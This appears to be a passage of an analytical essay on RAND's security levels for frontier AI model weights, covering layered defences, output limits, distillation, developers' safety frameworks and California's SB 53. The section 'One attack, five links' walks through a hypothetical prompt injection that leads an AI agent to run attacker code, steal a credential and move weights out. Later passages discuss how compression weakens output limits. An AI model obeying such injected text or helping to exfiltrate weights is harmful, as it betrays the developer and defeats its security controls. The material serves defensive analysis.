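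The finished levels don't follow the rule exactly, because RAND revised them over several rounds of discussion with its experts. Under the rule, defences against prompt-triggered code execution belong in SL1. But the first measures against manipulated prompts appear in SL2, where the developer puts a secret instruction ahead of each user's prompt and trains the model on known attacks. RAND considers AI-specific measures less reliable than most of the others, which may be why it doesn't ask a company with only basic security to adopt them. The rule puts defences against extraction in SL4, but monitoring for it starts in SL3, probably because the same system can also monitor for distillation. Adding noise to the log-probabilities doesn't start until SL4.

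The discussions also produced requirements that aren't specific to any one vector, such as the number of independent security layers. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail, and testers treat one layer's failure as a failure of the whole system.

| Level | Main protections it adds for weights | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Encryption, access control, a log of who opened the weights | No requirement |
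| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys for staff, outside testing | No requirement |
| SL3 | A few central copies, interfaces that make copying hard, a programme against insider threats | 2 |
| SL4 | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, specialised hardware for every outside connection | 4 |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network or purpose-built secure hardware, armed guards, nobody working alone | 8 |

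The layers help explain why SL5 is so much stricter than SL4, even though the rule adds only military takeover at that level. The strongest states mostly use the same kinds of attack as other states, but with more zero-days and better techniques, so a defender has to assume several layers will fail.

RAND says that SL5 is currently impossible to achieve and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also said the weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

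Security requirements based on scores also become outdated when the scores do. For example, defences against individual zero-days begin at SL2, but the rule would move them to SL1 if AI models have raised an amateur's chance of success above 20%. A company that treats the 2024 levels as a fixed checklist would miss this change. RAND says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and expects them to need correction.

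### One attack, five links

Suppose a developer uses an AI agent to repair its training jobs, and an attacker wants the weights of an unreleased model. The table shows how an attack could start with a piece of text and end with the theft of the weight files.

| Link | What happens | RAND's category | A defence that breaks the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected prompt | The agent reads text that the attacker put in outside material | AI-specific | Keeping agents that read outside text away from internal systems |
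| Code in the agent's environment | The agent runs the attacker's code | AI-specific, overlapping with running unauthorised code | A sandbox that runs only approved programs |
| Stolen credential | The code finds a key within its reach | Compromising existing credentials | Short-lived keys with narrow permissions |
| Weight store | The attacker uses the key to ask for the weights | Compromising existing credentials, or bypassing the security system if the key opens a poorly guarded copy | An interface that never returns the weights themselves |
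| Transfer out | The files leave the company's network | No separate entry for an ordinary network transfer | A limit on outgoing data |

The attack begins with an AI-specific vector, but the developer can stop it without solving prompt injection. Any one of these defences would be enough if it worked perfectly. The last three also help against an intruder who got in through a flawed model server or a malicious package, since that intruder still has to reach the weights and move them out.

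Some of RAND's measures would block a step in one version of this attack but not in another. At SL2, staff need a hardware security key for sensitive actions, so malware with only a stolen password can't impersonate them. But an automated training job has no one to touch a key, so it needs its own credential, which the attacker's code may be able to use.

The interface to the weights is a stronger barrier. At SL3, even authorised staff can't read the weights directly. RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to make full copies, and that several people, including a senior executive, should approve each copy. It warns that leaving out a copy command isn't enough, because someone could collect all the weights through software that returns them one at a time.

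SL4 adds confidential computing, in which the hardware decrypts the weights inside a sealed environment and lets only the model's answers out. As the NEAR AI breach showed, such an environment doesn't protect against flaws in the software inside it, so RAND would allow only audited code that can't output the weights or their decryption key.

Scores for single vectors are a poor guide to how likely a chain like this is to succeed. If each of the five links has a 50% chance of success and the links are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If the stolen credential also opens the weight store and lets its holder switch off the limit on outgoing data, the last three links become one, and the chance of success rises to 12.5% (0.5³). It rises because the company gave one credential too many powers, even though no individual vector became easier.

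A company also has to consider alternative routes to the weights. If an attacker has two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, there is a 19% chance that at least one works. Closing one completely still leaves a 10% chance. This is why RAND warns that investing more in one category doesn't make up for gaps in another, and gives the example of a well-protected company that loses its weights through a forgotten copy.

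RAND acknowledges that its vector analysis doesn't capture attackers' ability to combine vectors creatively. Combinations influenced the security levels only indirectly, through the experts' advice. The list is therefore a good starting point for finding combinations, but a company has to identify them itself, based on its own accounts, permissions and networks.

### Limits on outgoing data

Many routes to the weights end with someone sending out a large file, so a limit on outgoing data protects against attacks the defender didn't foresee. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing language models' answers, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whichever vector they used. This guarantee covers only the connections that the limit controls, so it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

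At 1 gigabit per second, an intruder could send out 2 terabytes in about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes 18.5 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. But a slower connection only delays the theft unless someone is monitoring it or the company also limits the total amount of data that can be sent out.

RAND proposes different limits at its top three levels:

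- **SL3:** Researchers who run their own code on the weights could work on a server whose total output stays below, for example, 1% of the weights' size per year. This is one of several permitted ways to work with weights.
- **SL4:** A hardware limit covers every continuous connection out of the protected area, with a suggested total of 5% of the weights' size per year.
- **SL5:** No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave a completely isolated network by any means, and several people must review and approve each transfer.

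For a 2-terabyte model, the SL4 limit allows 100 gigabytes a year, an average of about 25 kilobits per second. The SL5 limit is higher, at 600 gigabytes a year, but an SL5 company must also meet the SL4 requirements. SL5's extra protection comes from the isolation and the human approval rather than the limit.

RAND's SL3 examples aren't quite consistent. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. One account would need about 167 years to send out 2 terabytes, but all 50 together could do it in 40 months. Their combined 600 gigabytes a year would far exceed the suggested 1% of that total, or 20 gigabytes. Individual quotas therefore need a shared limit, especially if an intruder might control several accounts.

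Published work, including *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), finds that compression can considerably weaken this protection. For this reason, RAND recommends that companies set limits as though the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. The 2-terabyte model would then count as 200 gigabytes, and the 5% limit would fall to 10 gigabytes a year.

A popular public service would struggle to stay under such a low limit. If customers send 100 million requests a day and each answer has 500 tokens, at about 4 bytes per token, the answers alone would total 200 gigabytes a day. The service would use up its yearly limit of 100 gigabytes in 12 hours.

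This conflict may explain why the experts RAND consulted disagreed so strongly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they wouldn't significantly hinder legitimate use, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to it. Both views could be reasonable for different parts of a company. A training cluster rarely needs to send terabytes to the outside world, so a strict limit there should cause little disruption, but a public API sends out answers all day, so a strict limit could interfere with normal use.

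Compression can also help the defender, because text is usually easier to compress than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests putting the most capable model behind a less capable one. The weaker model would write the full answer and send only brief questions to the stronger one, so very little data would need to leave the most protected area. Limits on outgoing data could then be much tighter, but customers would accept this setup only if the answers were nearly as good as the stronger model's own.

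An intruder with administrator access may be able to raise a limit set in software. For SL4, RAND therefore wants hardware to impose the limit, for instance through cables that can carry only a certain amount of data.

### Does one threat model cover distillation?

A distiller can skip every step in the chain above. They don't need to inject code, steal an employee's credentials or gain access to the weight store, because the developer's own interface sends them the model outputs they train on.

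Limits on outgoing data offer little protection against distillation. If each of the 800,000 examples used to train DeepSeek's distilled models contained 10,000 tokens, at 4 bytes per token, the whole set would be 32 gigabytes. That is 1.6% of the size of a 2-terabyte model, well below the suggested SL4 limit of 5% a year. The 1,000 examples that Muennighoff and colleagues used would take up about 40 megabytes at the same length. A limit low enough to prevent distillation would also block most of the company's customers.

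Restricting each account works better, but only if the distiller has few accounts. RAND estimates that extracting all the weights through the model's answers would probably take months at 100 tokens per second. That estimate looks far too short for a frontier model. Even at the maximum of about 16.6 bits per token, one account would need around 300 years to receive the 16 trillion bits in a 2-terabyte model. Distillation needs much less output, so at the same speed one account could collect DeepSeek's 8 billion tokens in about two and a half years, and 1,000 accounts could do it in less than a day. Finding groups of related accounts is therefore much more useful against distillation than slowing each account.

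A company could reach SL5, the highest security level, and still have competitors training their models on its model's answers. One of RAND's SL5 proposals would keep the weights inside specialised tamper-resistant hardware that can run and fine-tune the model but never release the weights. RAND considers this far more robust than its other approaches, but says it doesn't protect against abuse of legitimate APIs.

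RAND includes distillation among its attack vectors but says that guarding against misuse of legitimate APIs is outside its scope. It addresses the overlap between distillation and API misuse with a few measures, such as monitoring queries. Many more of its measures protect files and the systems around them.

Analysts still have good reasons to consider both kinds of attack together. An intruder could use a stolen employee account to remove a customer's query limits, as in RAND's example, and the same monitoring team may see evidence of both attacks. A developer's rival could also gain some of the same capabilities by either route.

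A single scale of protection can't describe both weight theft and distillation well. A thief needs access to the weights, and usually needs most of the file before it is useful. Distillation gives partial results from the start, and the distiller can decide when the student model is good enough. A single rating such as "SL4" would mainly measure how hard it is to steal the files, and would be a poor guide to how hard it is to imitate the model.

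RAND has already made a similar split for know-how. In a 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed the original levels "weight security levels" and added five "insight security levels". Protecting an insight requires a suitable weight security level plus further measures, but the two levels don't have to match. A company might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights.

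Distillation could have a similar scale, which might measure how many useful answers a distiller can collect before the provider stops them and how much a student model improves from those answers. One map of possible attacks would then cover both groups of vectors, with separate targets for keeping the files secret and limiting imitation. Nobody yet has a reliable way to set the target for imitation, because the value of an answer depends so much on the student model and the task.

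### What developers have committed to

When RAND published its levels in 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies that tied safeguards to a model's capabilities. RAND said such policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures and offered its levels as a rough blueprint.

Google DeepMind has used the levels most directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends protection roughly in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. Even SL4 is meant to stop only ordinary state operations, not the top-priority ones in OC5.

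The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical capability thresholds and requires security controls to match. It describes the controls by type, such as access management and supply-chain security, instead of adopting RAND's levels. These controls cover several of the routes in RAND's table, but without the levels it is harder for an outsider to tell which class of attacker OpenAI expects to stop.

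Anthropic used its own scale of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which combine rules on misuse with rules on security. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, partly to prevent theft of the weights (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The security standard was meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically with novel attacks, and insiders with unusually extensive access to the systems that handle weights. This is fairly close to RAND's SL3, except that SL3 includes those insiders.

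Anthropic has since reorganised the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of Anthropic's own goals and regular risk reports. It now covers the ASLs only in an appendix of notes. Anthropic describes the roadmap as a public "forcing function" to help its departments coordinate on large projects. A roadmap can show what a company is working towards, but it is weaker than a promise to have certain protections in place before releasing a model.

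The difficulty of stopping states seems to have been one reason for the change. According to *responsible scaling policy v3*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible". If the summary is accurate, Anthropic applied RAND's claim too broadly. RAND uses those words only about SL5, which concerns a handful of top-priority operations. SL4 would protect against most standard state operations, and RAND considers it expensive and disruptive but doesn't call it impossible.

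### What the law requires

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should state which attackers their security is meant to withstand. The list must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects. The developer's own assessment of its models therefore partly determines whether the list includes foreign intelligence services.

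The code's more detailed measures cover stored weights, the interfaces to them, insider threats and independent security testing. Together, these address most of the steps in the hypothetical attack. The code also uses the term "model theft", but these measures mainly address literal copying of the weights and would do little to stop a customer from training a student model on the model's answers.

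California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main security requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

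SB 53 thus covers both insiders and outsiders, but doesn't specify how capable an attacker the protection must withstand. A developer could comply with this clause by aiming for either SL2 or SL4, provided it described its approach honestly and followed it. Distillation probably falls outside the clause, because the distiller doesn't modify or receive the model's weights. Extraction is less clear, because someone who computes exact weights from a model's answers has arguably caused a transfer.

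Letting each company decide its level of protection has some advantages. A law that listed today's best measures could soon be out of date, and publishing a detailed security plan might help attackers. But a framework is hard to judge if it calls for "appropriate" security without naming the attackers that security should stop. Legislators could require companies to name those attackers and have an outside team test the protection, while keeping the technical details private.

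RAND has also studied how governments enforce security rules in the nuclear, chemical and healthcare sectors, and found that successful systems need capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. SB 53 has an enforcement mechanism but leaves the security requirements largely to the developer. Anthropic's policy provides for some outside checking. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, has been able to request external review of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. Such a review is most useful for weight security if the reviewers can test entire routes to the weights, including the connections between systems that different teams control.
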